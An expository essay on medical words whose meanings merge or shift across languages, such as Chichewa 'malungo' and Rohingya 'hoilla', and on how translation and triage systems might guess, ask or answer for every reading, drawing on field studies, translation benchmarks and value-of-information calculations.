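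More than half of the people in the survey (109 of 202) didn't use a word for fever when they described one. They said that they were sick or mentioned a symptom such as a cough or muscle pain, so even a perfect entry for *Ta Nya Ghoe* would not have helped them.

### Borrowed medical words

A medical word borrowed from English or another European language does not always keep its medical meaning. In Bagamoyo District, on the Tanzanian coast, people say *homa ya malaria*, "malaria fever". Winch, Makemba and colleagues (1996), in *Local terminology for febrile illnesses in Bagamoyo District, Tanzania*, found that many people did not connect it with cerebral malaria in young children, severe anaemia or malaria in pregnancy, which are among the most dangerous consequences of the disease. A pregnant woman who tells a chatbot that she doesn't have *homa ya malaria* may still have malaria, and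 a leaflet about using bed nets to prevent *homa ya malaria* may mean little to a mother who is afraid of convulsions.

The problem remains when people write in English. Menaca, Pell and colleagues (2013), in *Local illness concepts and their relevance for the prevention and control*, studied malaria in pregnancy in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi through 285 interviews with pregnant women and many more with relatives and health workers. In Kenya and central Ghana, most people used the English words "malaria" or "fever". Across the study, some women said they had malaria when health workers thought otherwise, and health workers diagnosed malaria in women who had not recognised it. One respondent in Kenya had diagnosed herself with malaria based only on a skin complaint, which doctors do not consider a symptom of the disease.

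Borrowed words in Rohingya have narrowed in a different way. Translators without Borders, a language charity, describes several of them in *A Healthy Discussion* (2019), a guide for health workers who treat Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. *Niyana* comes from "pneumonia", but Rohingya speakers use it only for babies, usually those under a year old. They call the same disease *salim* or *araiya* in older children and adults. A program that translates "your father has pneumonia" with *niyana* has therefore used the wrong word. *Sekap* comes from "checkup" and means only a check-up during pregnancy.

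The guide's best-known example is *hoilla*, the Rohingya word for liver, which people also use for the heart in someone's chest. A patient may say *aaar hoilla dufdufar*, literally "my liver is palpitating", while moving a palm up and down the chest. The gesture suggests chest pain, but a word-for-word translation points the doctor to the wrong organ. The guide attributes this use of *hoilla* to a mistaken belief about where the liver is. The word need not reflect such a belief, since English speakers complain of heartburn without believing that anything is wrong with their hearts.

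Translating "heart" into Rohingya also takes care, because *dil* is the heart that feels emotion, while the heart of a slaughtered cow is *aam*, which also means "mango". Human interpreters can make mistakes too, because many in the camps speak Chittagonian, a closely related language of Bangladesh. For example, *kinni* means "kidney" in Rohingya, which borrowed the word from English, but "to buy something" in Chittagonian.

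Other infections raise similar difficulties. *Translating best practice into real practice* describes how two translators put an English sexual health survey into Vietnamese. For chlamydia, one used a general term for venereal disease, and the other used the word for gonorrhoea with "Chlamydia bacteria" in brackets. Someone who had once had gonorrhoea could truthfully have answered yes to either version. *Illness perceptions and explanatory models of viral hepatitis B & C* reports that some Cambodian migrants called hepatitis B "yellow skin", which is also a sign of several other diseases.

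### What a mother's word says about her child's blood

A mother's word for her child's illness works rather like a diagnostic test. Its sensitivity is the share of children with the disease whose mothers use the word, and its specificity is the share of children without the disease whose mothers don't use it.

*A pilot study to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy of local terminology* (Bisika, 2009) measured both for four Chichewa expressions. The fieldwork took place in 1996 in a rice-growing community in Zomba District, southern Malawi. Parents and other carers, mostly mothers, brought 40 sick children under five to mobile clinics and described the illness in their own words. A nurse and a laboratory assistant took a drop of blood from each child's finger, and a technician checked it for malaria parasites under a microscope. The published percentages imply the following counts.

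| Expression | Infected children (24) | Uninfected children (16) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Malungo* | 10 | 1 | 42% | 94% |
| *Kutentha thupi* (hot body) | 5 | 5 | 21% | 69% |
| *Kukhosomola* (coughing) | 4 | 3 | 17% | 81% |
| *Kutsegula m'mimba* (diarrhoea) | 2 | 2 | 8% | 88% |

Mothers used each expression for fewer than half of the infected children. Bisika seems to have counted only one expression per child, since the table accounts for 32 children and the mothers of another seven could not describe the symptoms. A mother who said *malungo* might well have agreed that her child was also hot and coughing. If the counts don't overlap, a system that treated either *malungo* or *kutentha thupi* as a warning would have flagged 15 of the 24 infected children and wrongly flagged six of the 16 others.

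*Malungo* looks much better when a mother does say it. Ten of the eleven children had parasites, or 91 per cent. But 60 per cent of all the children in the study had parasites, and the same word is weaker evidence where malaria is rarer. The likelihood ratio makes it possible to adjust for this. It measures how much more often the word comes up for infected children than for uninfected ones:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.417 ÷ 0.0625 ≈ 6.7

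If the mother says *malungo*, the odds of infection are 6.7 times what they were before she spoke. If she doesn't say it, the multiplier is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, or about 0.62.

Infection rates, and therefore the starting odds, vary widely within neighbouring Mozambique. *Healthcare-seeking behaviour of fever cases in Magude district, southern Mozambique* (Cuinhane, Montaña Lopez and colleagues, 2025) cites a national survey that found malaria parasites in 32.3 per cent of children under five. The rate was 0.3 per cent in Maputo province, in the south, and 54.7 per cent in Nampula, in the north. At the national rate the odds are 0.323 ÷ 0.677, or 0.48. Multiplying them by 6.7 gives 3.2, a probability of 76 per cent.

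| Share of children infected | Chance of infection if the mother says *malungo* | Chance if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (Maputo province) | 2% | 0.2% |
| 32.3% (Mozambique) | 76% | 23% |
| 54.7% (Nampula) | 89% | 43% |
| 60% (Bisika's clinics) | 91% | 48% |

The Mozambican rows are only an illustration, because they combine a Malawian word with infection rates for all children, and sick children would have higher rates. Still, the first row shows that when infection is rare, most children whose mothers say *malungo* can be uninfected. Among 1,000 children in a place like Maputo province, three would have parasites. The mother of one of those three would say *malungo*, and so would the mothers of about 62 uninfected children.

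The last column matters just as much for safety because, where malaria is common, a child whose mother never says *malungo* may still have close to an even chance of being infected. A program that sorts messages by urgency could raise a child's priority when the word appears, but it should not treat the word's absence as a reason to lower it.

These figures come from very few children. If one more mother of an uninfected child had said *malungo*, the likelihood ratio would have been 3.3, and the 76 per cent would drop to 61. At the lower end of Bisika's confidence interval for specificity, 72 per cent, it would drop to 41. Bisika calls the study a pilot and asks for a larger one, but also describes *malungo* and *kutentha thupi* as comparable to laboratory tests. They are clearly not comparable in sensitivity, since the paper quotes a sensitivity of 94 per cent for one rapid test. Bisika's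 more cautious suggestion, that health workers could use the words to pick out children for a blood test, fits the data better. Even a positive blood test leaves some doubt, because a child can carry parasites and have a fever from something else.

Sensitivity and specificity also don't measure what the mother meant. She may mean malaria in the full medical sense and be wrong about her child, in which case "malaria" is still the correct translation. Or she may mean only that the child is hot, and the child may have malaria anyway. A translator has to convey her meaning, while a triage program has to estimate the child's risk. A chatbot that does both can easily pass on a mother's guess to a nurse as though it were a medical finding. To avoid this, it could give the nurse the original word and both of its meanings, or ask the mother about signs such as convulsions instead of the name of the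 illness.

### Harm from words, from beliefs and from lack of care

Many of the children in these studies died, but it would be wrong to blame vocabulary for every death. A rough test of whether vocabulary mattered in a given case is whether a perfect translation would have changed what happened.

It probably would not have changed much for the woman who left the dispensary in Rufiji. She and the staff could both see that the child was convulsing. She left because of what she believed about injections, a belief Beiersmann and colleagues also found in Burkina Faso. Someone could have explained to her that the clinic's treatment was still the right one, but that would have required persuasion and trust. The word does matter, since a separate name makes it easier to think of *degedege* as a separate disease with its own cure. A system that translates *degedege* as "malaria" hides that belief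 from the nurse, who then has no reason to address it.

Poverty, distance and poor services explain much of the late or inadequate treatment. In the Burkina Faso study, 51 of the 100 children never reached a modern health facility during their last illness. Families blamed lack of money in 13 cases and the speed of the illness in another 13, while 17 had no specific reason recorded. In the survey of Kilombero and Ulanga, 71 of 80 children with a fever got a malaria drug, but only 22.5 per cent got the right treatment promptly, and clearer words for the illness would not have corrected the doses. Munthali's *Managing Malaria in Under-Five Children in a Rural Malawian Village* lists beliefs about the cause of malaria as one reason for late treatment in northern Malawi, alongside distance and drug shortages at clinics.

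Harm from a misunderstood word is harder to find in these studies, partly because few of them looked for it. The closest evidence is from the Rohingya camps, in Translators without Borders' *Hospital cleaner as interpreter* (2022). Only 11 of 29 patients felt they could usually explain their health problems, and 21 had never had an interpreter. When staff and patients could not understand each other, staff sometimes called in a cleaner to interpret. Yet only two of the ten medical staff saw language as a challenge in their own work with patients. One counsellor, who put his understanding of Rohingya at about 50 per cent, assumed patients understood him because they had never complained.

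That is a gap between whole languages, and nobody counted how much of it came from words like *hoilla*. One man said he had told staff he had jaundice and got no medicine for it. They may have misunderstood him, run out of the medicine, or decided he had something else. The interviews don't show which, and a patient in that position has little chance of finding out. Eleven of the 29 said they would have no opportunity to correct a misunderstanding.

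On the Thai-Myanmar border, the obstacles of language and legal status are easier to tell apart. Khirikoekkong and colleagues found that migrants with secure legal papers had about five times the odds of using a public hospital for a lasting fever, compared with those who had none. A translation app could convey both readings of *Ta Nya Ghoe* to a Thai doctor, but a migrant without papers would still risk arrest and deportation on the way to the hospital.

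## The view that context is usually enough

People whose language uses one word for several medical meanings usually understand each other. A Malawian mother who tells her neighbour that the baby has *malungo* seldom needs to define the word. English speakers manage just as well with "cold", which can mean an infection or a feeling. On this view, an AI system should work out the meaning from the rest of the message, as the neighbour does, and then answer. Asking a question takes time and may puzzle someone who thinks they have already been clear.

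Languages also tend to keep separate words for meanings that come up in the same contexts, though there are exceptions, such as pain and sickness. So when two meanings share a word, the surrounding words should usually be enough to tell them apart.

### How people deal with ambiguous wording

People also seem to ask about ambiguous wording less often than one might expect. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) compared people with language models in 100 typed conversations from a building game. One player, the architect, can see a target structure and gives instructions to the other, the builder, who places coloured blocks. Experts had marked where an instruction could refer to more than one thing, such as "the red end" when a row of red blocks has two ends.

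Sixteen of these ambiguous references were to objects in the game, and the builders asked about none of them. Another 24 were to something said earlier, and only one had a related question nearby. The researchers then gave the same conversations to several language models. Llama 3.3 70B asked the most relevant questions, but it identified only five of the 16 ambiguous objects, although its instructions required it to ask whenever something might be unclear.

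Guessing worked for the builders partly because much of the ambiguity was harmless. When an architect types "that's perfect", it hardly matters what "that" is. Mistakes were also easier to undo than a wrong dose that a parent has given a child. When one builder misunderstood "the previous one", the architect replied "not the one you just placed", and the builder moved the blocks and asked "like that?"

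The builders asked 182 clarifying questions and another 218 to confirm that they had done the right thing. They asked when an instruction left out something they needed, such as the colour of the blocks or the direction of a row. A message saying that a child drank *pharmakon* leaves out something just as necessary. The study is therefore a good reason not to query every vague "this" or "that", but a weak reason to guess when the two readings call for different actions.

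### Lexical selection as a choice based on the sentence

Barua, Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Using Language Models to Disambiguate Lexical Choices in Translation*, define lexical selection formally. The source sentence is a sequence of words, *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). One of them, *x*ᵢ, has a set of possible translations, *V* = {*v*₁, …, *v*ₖ}. The task is to choose the translation in *V* that best fits the whole sentence. A system that works with probabilities would choose

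*v*\* = the *v* in *V* with the highest P(*v* | *x*)

where P(*v* | *x*) is the probability that *v* is the right translation, given the sentence. For *pharmakon*, *V* is {medicine, poison}. With only two candidates, the calculation is easier to follow as odds:

odds of poison after reading = odds of poison before reading × P(rest of the message | poison) ÷ P(rest of the message | medicine)

The final ratio is a likelihood ratio, like the one for *malungo*, but for the wording of a message.

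Suppose that one in ten messages to a clinic containing *pharmakon* is about poison and the rest are about medicine, so the odds of poison are 1:9 before we read the message. (These numbers are invented.) A mother writes: "The doctor gave us *pharmakon* for my son's cough. Should he take it before or after food?" If such a message is 1,000 times more likely when the word means medicine, the odds of poison drop to 1:9,000. The meaning is then clear enough from context that asking her about it would only waste her time.

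Another mother writes: "My son drank some *pharmakon* an hour ago and now he is sleepy. What should I do?" Cough syrup can make a child sleepy, and so can many poisons. If the message fits both readings equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of poison stay at 1 to 9. The system chooses "medicine" and is right nine times out of ten, but it misreads every poisoning described in these words. Even if the message fitted "poison" twice as well as "medicine", the probability of poison would rise only to 18 per cent, and the system would still choose "medicine".

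The second message is about as long as the first, so the amount of context doesn't explain the difference. Adding that the bottle was in the shed, next to the rat traps, would help separate the readings, but adding the boy's age and weight would only make the message longer.

### What tests of word choice have found

Early work looked for rules to help people choose between translations. Spanish has two words for a wall, *pared* for an indoor one and *muro* for an outdoor one. Chaudhary, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *When is Wall a Pared and when a Muro?*, searched millions of translated sentences for English words that, like "wall", translators had regularly rendered in two or more ways. They found 157 for Spanish and 707 for Greek. For each word, they trained a simple program to predict the translation from nearby words, and turned the most useful clues into rules. For example, "stone"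 near "wall" points to *muro*.

The program chose correctly 67 per cent of the time for Spanish, compared with 59 per cent for always choosing the most common translation. A neural network, whose reasoning is harder to turn into rules, reached 71 per cent. The results for Greek were similar. The researchers had not removed sentences that a human reader would find unclear, which may partly explain the modest scores. Learners of the two languages reached 81 per cent after about 20 practice questions when they had the rules, but needed more than 40 without them.

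Barua and colleagues applied the same search to nine more languages, from Afrikaans to Telugu. Farsi, for example, has separate words for dried dates (*khorma*), soft fresh dates (*rotab*) and unripe dates (*kharak*). Their test set, DTAiLS, has 1,377 pairs of sentences. GPT-4 chose the right word in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the language. Two much smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 1.1 7B, did worse in seven of the nine languages than a program that always chose the most common word. When the researchers gave these models rules written by GPT-4, such as a description of each kind of date, their accuracy rose by up to 23 percentage points. Barua and colleagues concluded that the small models could apply such distinctions but often lacked knowledge of them.

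*DiBiMT* (Martelli, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) is closer than DTAiLS to the problem of medicine and poison, because it tests words with clearly different meanings rather than shades of a single meaning. Systems must translate its 667 English sentences into eight languages. In "He poured a shot of whiskey", a Spanish translation should use a word for a small drink and not *inyección*, an injection. The systems tested, now several years old, had most trouble with a word's less common meanings. If the same holds for merged medical words, and people write about medicine more often than poison, a system will make the more dangerous mistake, taking poison for medicine, more often than the reverse.

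Iyer, Chen and Birch (2023), in *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, raised accuracy on an earlier version of DiBiMT by up to 15 points. They did this by showing a model other sentences that used the word in the same sense, or by training it further on ambiguous sentences.

Context can also mislead. Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020), in *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, studied "attractors", words that often appear with one sense of an ambiguous word. They scored each sentence by how strongly, on average, its words were associated with each sense, and used the scores to look for sentences likely to make a system choose the wrong one. "The doctor asked which *pharmakon* the boy had drunk" could be such a sentence, because "doctor" is usually associated with medicine,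 but this doctor may be treating a poisoning.

### Newer models

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had more than 50 models translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back. Thirteen of the sentences depend on a word with several senses, such as "The composer scored the film", where "composer" shows that "scored" is about music. While looking for harder sentences to add, they found that many kinds of error documented in 2024 and 2025 had largely disappeared from the best models. The most persistent problem was keeping track of who did what in passages about two people of the same sex.

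The improvement is uneven across languages. Translation quality correlated strongly (0.86) with the amount of web text available for training in each language. Translations were much worse for languages with little text, such as Fijian and Kinyarwanda, though the gap is narrowing. Many of the languages that CLICS lists as having one word for both medicine and poison, such as Epena and Cofán, probably have little text online too.

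Models do worse on a test designed to be difficult. For *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), volunteers submitted 3,456 examples in 109 languages, 73 per cent of them for translation into English. The organisers accepted an example only if at least eight of ten automatic translations failed. Words with several senses play a part in 946 of the examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 29 models, passed about 42 per cent of the examples used for scoring. The organisers call the benchmark a stress test, so this figure is weak evidence of how often a model fails on ordinary messages.

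A follow-up experiment is more relevant to merged words. Each example comes with rules for checking the translation. One rule is that *babka*, which means "grandmother" in several Slavic languages, refers to a pastry in this sentence. On average, models passed 7.3 per cent of the examples without the rules and 89.8 per cent with them. When the models had to write their own rules before translating, they passed only 13 per cent. The large gain from the human rules is not surprising, because some of them give away the answer. But a model that could spot the risky word by itself should have gained much more from writing its own rules. Zouhar and colleagues had also checked that an expert could translate each example from the same input, so the context was sufficient and the models still failed to use it.

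Both this experiment and DTAiLS suggest giving a system written rules about risky words, but wrong rules can do harm. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) told nine models, including GPT-5.5, that familiar Chinese words had new meanings, such as "apple" for the word for "programmer", and then asked for translations into English. The models used the new meaning 86 per cent of the time when it suited the sentence, and still used it 64 per cent of the time when the sentence suited the old one. Seven of the nine models followed the false definition more often than not even when told to ignore it.

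Changing "means" to "may mean" made the models rely more on the sentence. They used the new meaning 75 per cent of the time when it fitted and 39 per cent of the time when it didn't. A hospital that adds *malungo* to its system's instructions should therefore write that it "may mean malaria or any fever". If the wording is "means malaria", the system may well report malaria when a mother is describing a chill from the rain.

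### What the tests leave out

These scores mostly come from sentences whose meaning was clear to human readers. To build DTAiLS, Barua and colleagues asked three native speakers of each language to read English sentences and choose a translation for one word. They kept a sentence only if at least two of the three chose the original translator's word, which left between 59 per cent of sentences (for Farsi) and 81 per cent (for Latvian). GPT-4's scores of 67 to 85 per cent therefore don't measure how well it would handle the sentences they dropped.

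The true share of clear sentences could be lower than 59 per cent. If three people guess between two words, the majority will match the original half the time by luck. Suppose the Farsi speakers always had two options, were always right when the context was clear and guessed when it wasn't. Then a share *s* of clear sentences would produce a pass rate of *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting this equal to 0.59 gives *s* = 0.18. Real readers don't guess blindly, so 18 per cent is an extreme low estimate. There is also an error in the other direction, because either translation would have been acceptable in some of the dropped sentences.

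The selection of words matters as well. Barua and colleagues removed words with one dominant translation, using a measure called entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of cases in which translators used each option. *H* is 0.693 when two options are equally common, and the cut-off was 0.69. A word that meant medicine 95 per cent of the time and poison the other 5 per cent would score only 0.20. The test would leave it out, even though a medical system needs to notice rare, dangerous meanings.

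Other tests leave out unclear sentences too.

| Test | Direction | Sentences with unclear meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | English to Spanish and Greek | Not removed |
| DTAiLS | English to nine languages | Removed if most native speakers missed the original choice |
| DiBiMT | English to eight languages | Removed by annotators |
| Burkert and colleagues | English to 29 languages and back | Deliberately ambiguous sentences excluded |
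| *Last Translation Benchmark* | Mostly into English | Accepted only if an expert could translate the input well |

These rules are reasonable because a test needs right answers, and a sentence that supports two readings may not have one. But as a result, the tests measure how well a system uses context when there is enough of it. They can't show how often patients' messages contain enough.

Most of the tests also translate from English, whereas a patient's message to an English-speaking clinic has to be translated into English. The task has the same form in both directions, since English "date" covers meanings for which Farsi has separate words. But the clues in DTAiLS are in English, the language models have seen most. To translate a message from Goajiro, which has one word for medicine, poison and wood, a model would have to find the clues in Goajiro. Its scores on English sentences probably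 overstate how well it would do.

Some earlier tests did cover translation into English. Martelli and colleagues describe one with 20 ambiguous German words. Its designers left out *Stelle*. That word can mean a job or a place, but English "position" can mean either, so a translator doesn't have to choose. Sometimes a vague English word is the best way to translate a merged word. "Fever" might do for *malungo* in some messages, but English has no similarly vague word for *pharmakon*.

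### More context than one sentence

Supporters of inference can reply that these tests make the task harder than it is in practice. A system in a clinic rarely has to work from a single sentence. It may have the whole conversation and the patient's medical record. If a Russian patient's record lists an ulcer on her sole and she writes that her *noga* (leg or foot) hurts more today, she very likely means her foot.

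Models can use earlier sentences to interpret later ones. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, tested 12 models on pairs of English sentences in which translating the second into French depends on the first. For example, if the first sentence mentions a river, "it" in the second must be *la* if the river was translated as the feminine *rivière*, or *le* if it was translated as the masculine *fleuve*. The best models picked the right translation about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o reached 97 per cent on pronouns when told to reason step by step.

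The other half of that test measures consistency. If the French version of the first sentence uses *attaque* for "attack", the second should use it too. Repeating the word is good practice if the first choice was correct, but a system that wrongly translated *pharmakon* as "medicine" in a parent's first message could meet the same standard by repeating the error in every later message.

A medical record can also make the system more confident in a wrong guess. In the example of the sleepy boy, suppose the record lists a cough syrup. That reasonably makes "medicine" more likely. But a boy with cough syrup at home can still drink rat poison, and the system is less likely to consider that after reading the record.

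Even decisive context doesn't help if the listener overlooks it. If Willie Ramirez's mother really told his doctors that he had taken no drugs, they overlooked such context.

The reply is strongest when the clinic already knows the patient or the conversation has been going on for a while. It is weaker for a first message to a public chatbot, which has no patient record or earlier messages to consult. A photograph of the bottle might settle the meaning of *pharmakon* at once, but a frightened parent may not think to send one unless the system asks.

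## The view that the system should ask, or answer for every meaning

By asking a question, the system can learn something that the user left out. When a mother writes that her son drank some *pharmakon*, the system can ask what is written on the bottle's label before it decides what she meant. It can also write a reply that is right whichever meaning she had in mind. Researchers who favour these approaches accept that context often makes the meaning clear, but they don't want the system to guess when it doesn't.

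### Three ways to reply

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, describe three ways an assistant can handle an ambiguous question. It can answer under the most likely reading, ask the user which reading is right, or answer under several readings at once. In one of their examples, a question about how many national basketball championships Louisville has won could refer to the men's team or the women's. They argue that no approach is always best. For example, a long answer is awkward on a small screen, and some users dislike follow-up questions.

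Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, think an assistant should act at once if it is sure enough of the meaning, or if the user can easily correct it afterwards. Their system asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct wrong answers. Relying on later correction works less well for medical advice, since a parent may follow the wrong instructions before noticing the mistake.

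The case for asking first comes partly from interviews. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had ten Americans discuss their own symptoms with two chatbots. One chatbot answered immediately. The other asked at least four questions first, and eight of the ten participants preferred it. One participant said that working out how much information to give was sometimes a major difficulty. The chatbot's questions were about symptoms and medical history, so the study supports asking questions in general more than it supports asking which meaning of a word someone intends.

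Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, prefer a single reply that lists each reading next to its answer. This saves the user another round of conversation and shows which reading each answer assumes. They trained a small model to write such replies, rewarding it for covering as many valid answers as possible when a question was ambiguous and penalising it for inventing extra readings when the question was clear. They allowed up to five readings and suggest that asking the user may work better when there are more. Few merged medical words would exceed that limit, since even Goajiro *wunuʔu* has only three meanings in CLICS.

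### When a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of asking it. The statisticians Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out this principle in 1961, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. For a merged word with two readings, a simple version needs four numbers:

- *p* is the probability of the reading that the system would otherwise ignore.
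- *H* is the harm of acting on the wrong reading.
- *q* is the chance that the question gets a usable answer.
- *c* is the cost of asking, including the user's time and any harm from delay.

If the system guesses, the expected harm is *pH*. If it asks, it incurs the cost *c*, and it must still guess when it gets no usable answer, so the expected total is *c* + (1 − *q*)*pH*. Asking is better when this total is less than *pH*, which simplifies to:

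*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*

*CATWAY* (2026) derives the same kind of condition for robots that receive unclear instructions.

The numbers in the following examples are invented. One unit is the bother of answering one short question.

Suppose a Russian patient writes that her *noga* has ached for two weeks and asks for an appointment. The system rates "leg" as the more likely meaning, but gives "foot" a 40 per cent chance. Booking the wrong specialist would do 20 units of harm, and nine patients in ten would give a usable answer if asked. Asking would therefore prevent an expected 7.2 units of harm (*pqH* = 0.4 × 0.9 × 20). The burden of asking is only 1 unit, so the system should ask.

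By contrast, the system should simply answer the mother who wanted to know whether her son should take the *pharmakon* for his cough before or after food. Context had reduced the odds that the word meant poison to 1 in 9,000. Even if a mistake would do 1,000 units of harm and a clarifying question had an 80 per cent chance of success, *pqH* would be only 0.09.

The system has a harder choice with the mother whose son drank some *pharmakon* and is now sleepy. With a 10 per cent chance of poison and the same values for *q* and *H*, *pqH* is 80. If she could answer instantly, with *c* at 1, the system should ask. But she may take several minutes to reply, and the boy may need help right away, whether he drank poison or too much medicine. If the delay raises *c* to 100, asking is worse than guessing. But guessing "medicine" is also bad, with an expected harm of 100. The formula compares only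 asking and guessing, and leaves out the third possible reply, which is to answer for every meaning.

Dividing both sides by *qH* gives the lowest probability at which asking is worthwhile, *c* ÷ (*qH*). This threshold is about 6 per cent for the aching *noga*. For the sleepy boy, it is 12.5 per cent with the delay and 0.125 per cent without it. A system that always asks below some fixed level of confidence will therefore ask too often in some conversations and too rarely in others.

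Dong and colleagues tested this by mixing two guessing games. In one, a model had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point. In the other, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, for 10 points. The best confidence threshold changed with the penalty for asking a question. Their method, which calculates the value of each question, needed no such tuning and did at least as well as the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings across all their tasks. It did worse when the penalty was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, while a system that never asked scored 0. This is a reason for caution in emergencies, when the delay from each question is harmful.

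People weigh doubt and harm too, but perhaps not in the right proportions. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 120 people how they would respond to unclear instructions. A mistake meant opening the wrong kitchen cabinet in some scenarios and breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer in others. People were more inclined to ask when a mistake would do more harm, but only by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Having any doubt about the instruction made a difference of about 20 points. A system that learned when to ask by imitating people might therefore give too little weight to harm.

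### When one answer can serve both readings

An answer that covers both readings has its own drawbacks. Let *e* be the extra burden of reading it or following its more cautious advice, and *R* the expected harm that remains, for example because the user follows the wrong part. The system should choose this answer if *e* + *R* is lower than the expected burden and harm of either guessing or asking. The table compares the three replies for four messages, again with invented numbers.

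| Message | Guess | Ask first | Cover both readings | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should he take the *pharmakon* for his cough before or after food?" | 0.1 | 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Guess |
| "My *noga* has ached for two weeks. Can I see someone?" | 8 | 1.8 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Ask |
| "My son drank some *pharmakon* and now he is sleepy." | 100 | 120 | 5 + 10 = 15 | Cover both |
| "A neighbour gave us some *pharmakon*. How much should I give my son?" | 10 | 3 | 2 + 8 = 10 | Ask |

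For the third message, the urgent advice is the same under both readings. The mother should call a poison centre or an ambulance now and have the bottle with her. Poison centres advise on overdoses of medicine as well as on household poisons, so she will reach the right people either way. If the system gives this advice first, it can then ask what is on the label without delaying help. This removes most of the risk that made asking a poor choice, though she may still not get through or may dismiss the advice as a standard warning.

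No single answer is safe for the fourth message. A normal dose could kill the boy if the bottle holds poison (the table assumes a 1 per cent chance), but telling the mother to give him none could leave his illness untreated. Separate instructions for medicine and poison would not be enough, because the right dose also depends on which medicine it is, how strong it is and how much the boy weighs. The mother also may not know what the neighbour gave her. "What does the label say?" is therefore a better question than "Do you mean medicine or poison?"

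The same test works for other merged words. If a Malawian mother says her baby has *malungo*, advice to get a blood test makes sense whether she means malaria or any fever, at least where malaria is common. If she asks which drug to buy, the answer depends on which she means. Software that sorts messages for a nurse can use a label such as "possible poisoning" to cover both readings of *pharmakon* and put the message at the top of the queue.

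As with the warning label, a word-for-word translation of the reply would use *pharmakon* for both medicine and poison. A clarifying question can fail for the same reason, which would bring *q* close to zero. So the system has to describe the two things, perhaps as "something a doctor gave you" and "something for killing rats".

### How a model can check for more than one answer

Before a system can compare these costs, it has to detect that a message has more than one reading. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a model to test for this. In that paper and in *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), "clarification" means a rewording of the user's question that leaves only one answer, not a question put to the user.

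Their main example is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. They set three conditions for clarifications:

- **Uniqueness:** the reworded question must have exactly one answer. Adding "in the 1967 film" achieves this.
- **Faithfulness:** that answer must also be a valid answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has one answer, but it is about the wrong character.
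- **Answer equivalence:** rewordings that lead to the same answer count as one clarification, however different they look.

The last condition matches the test for a reply that covers both readings. "My son drank *pharmakon*. Should I call the poison centre?" contains an ambiguous word, but the answer is yes under either reading, so the question is not ambiguous by this definition. "How much should I give him?" is ambiguous because its answer depends on what is in the bottle.

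Tang and colleagues also distinguish world ambiguity from model ambiguity. World ambiguity is the number of correct answers a question has. Model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model knows and can give. The question about the snake has two correct answers, but a model that has only come across the 2016 film can give just one. Their method, CircleClar, estimates model ambiguity as follows:

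1. Ask the model several times to list every plausible answer, and merge answers that mean the same thing.
2. For each answer, have the model reword the question so that only this answer would be correct.
3. Give the model each reworded question several times.
4. Keep the original answer if it comes back more often than any other and in at least a set share of the attempts.

If no answers remain, the model should decline to answer. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if two or more remain, it should ask the user.

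They tested CircleClar with four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.5, on general-knowledge questions and database queries. It recovered the right set of answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, with the largest gains for smaller models. Overall, it also chose better between answering, asking and declining than a model simply given the decision rule in its instructions. It usually beat a method from *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), which shows a model several of its own draft responses before it chooses. However, Su and Cardie (2026) found in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models often recognise ambiguity without asking about it.

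CircleClar counts the answers but doesn't estimate how likely each reading is, so it can't supply *p*. It can also miss the dangerous reading of a merged word. A model that has learned Goajiro *wunuʔu* only as "medicine" will find one answer and give it. So will a model that recognises the "poison" reading but can't answer under it, because the method counts only readings that the model can answer. Tang and colleagues reason that a model cannot usefully act on an alternative outside its knowledge. That is fair for film trivia, but in a clinic the model could pass the message to a person. Finding two answers is therefore a good reason to ask, but a model that finds only one may still need to ask.

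### Whether people will put up with the questions

One objection is that people will stop using a system that keeps asking them questions. *The Logovista English-Japanese Machine Translation System* (2026) offers some support for this. Logovista users rarely used the tools that let them choose between possible translations of a word, and preferred fully automatic translation even when it was imperfect. These tools were optional, however, and a patient may be more willing to answer a direct question about her own health.

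Sayres and colleagues tested that willingness with 130 American adults, who each discussed a health question of their own with two chatbots. People rated the chatbot that asked questions as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but when they had to choose one for future use, neither was clearly more popular. The chatbots also had different screen layouts, so the questions may not fully explain the difference in ratings. The study did not measure whether the advice was correct.

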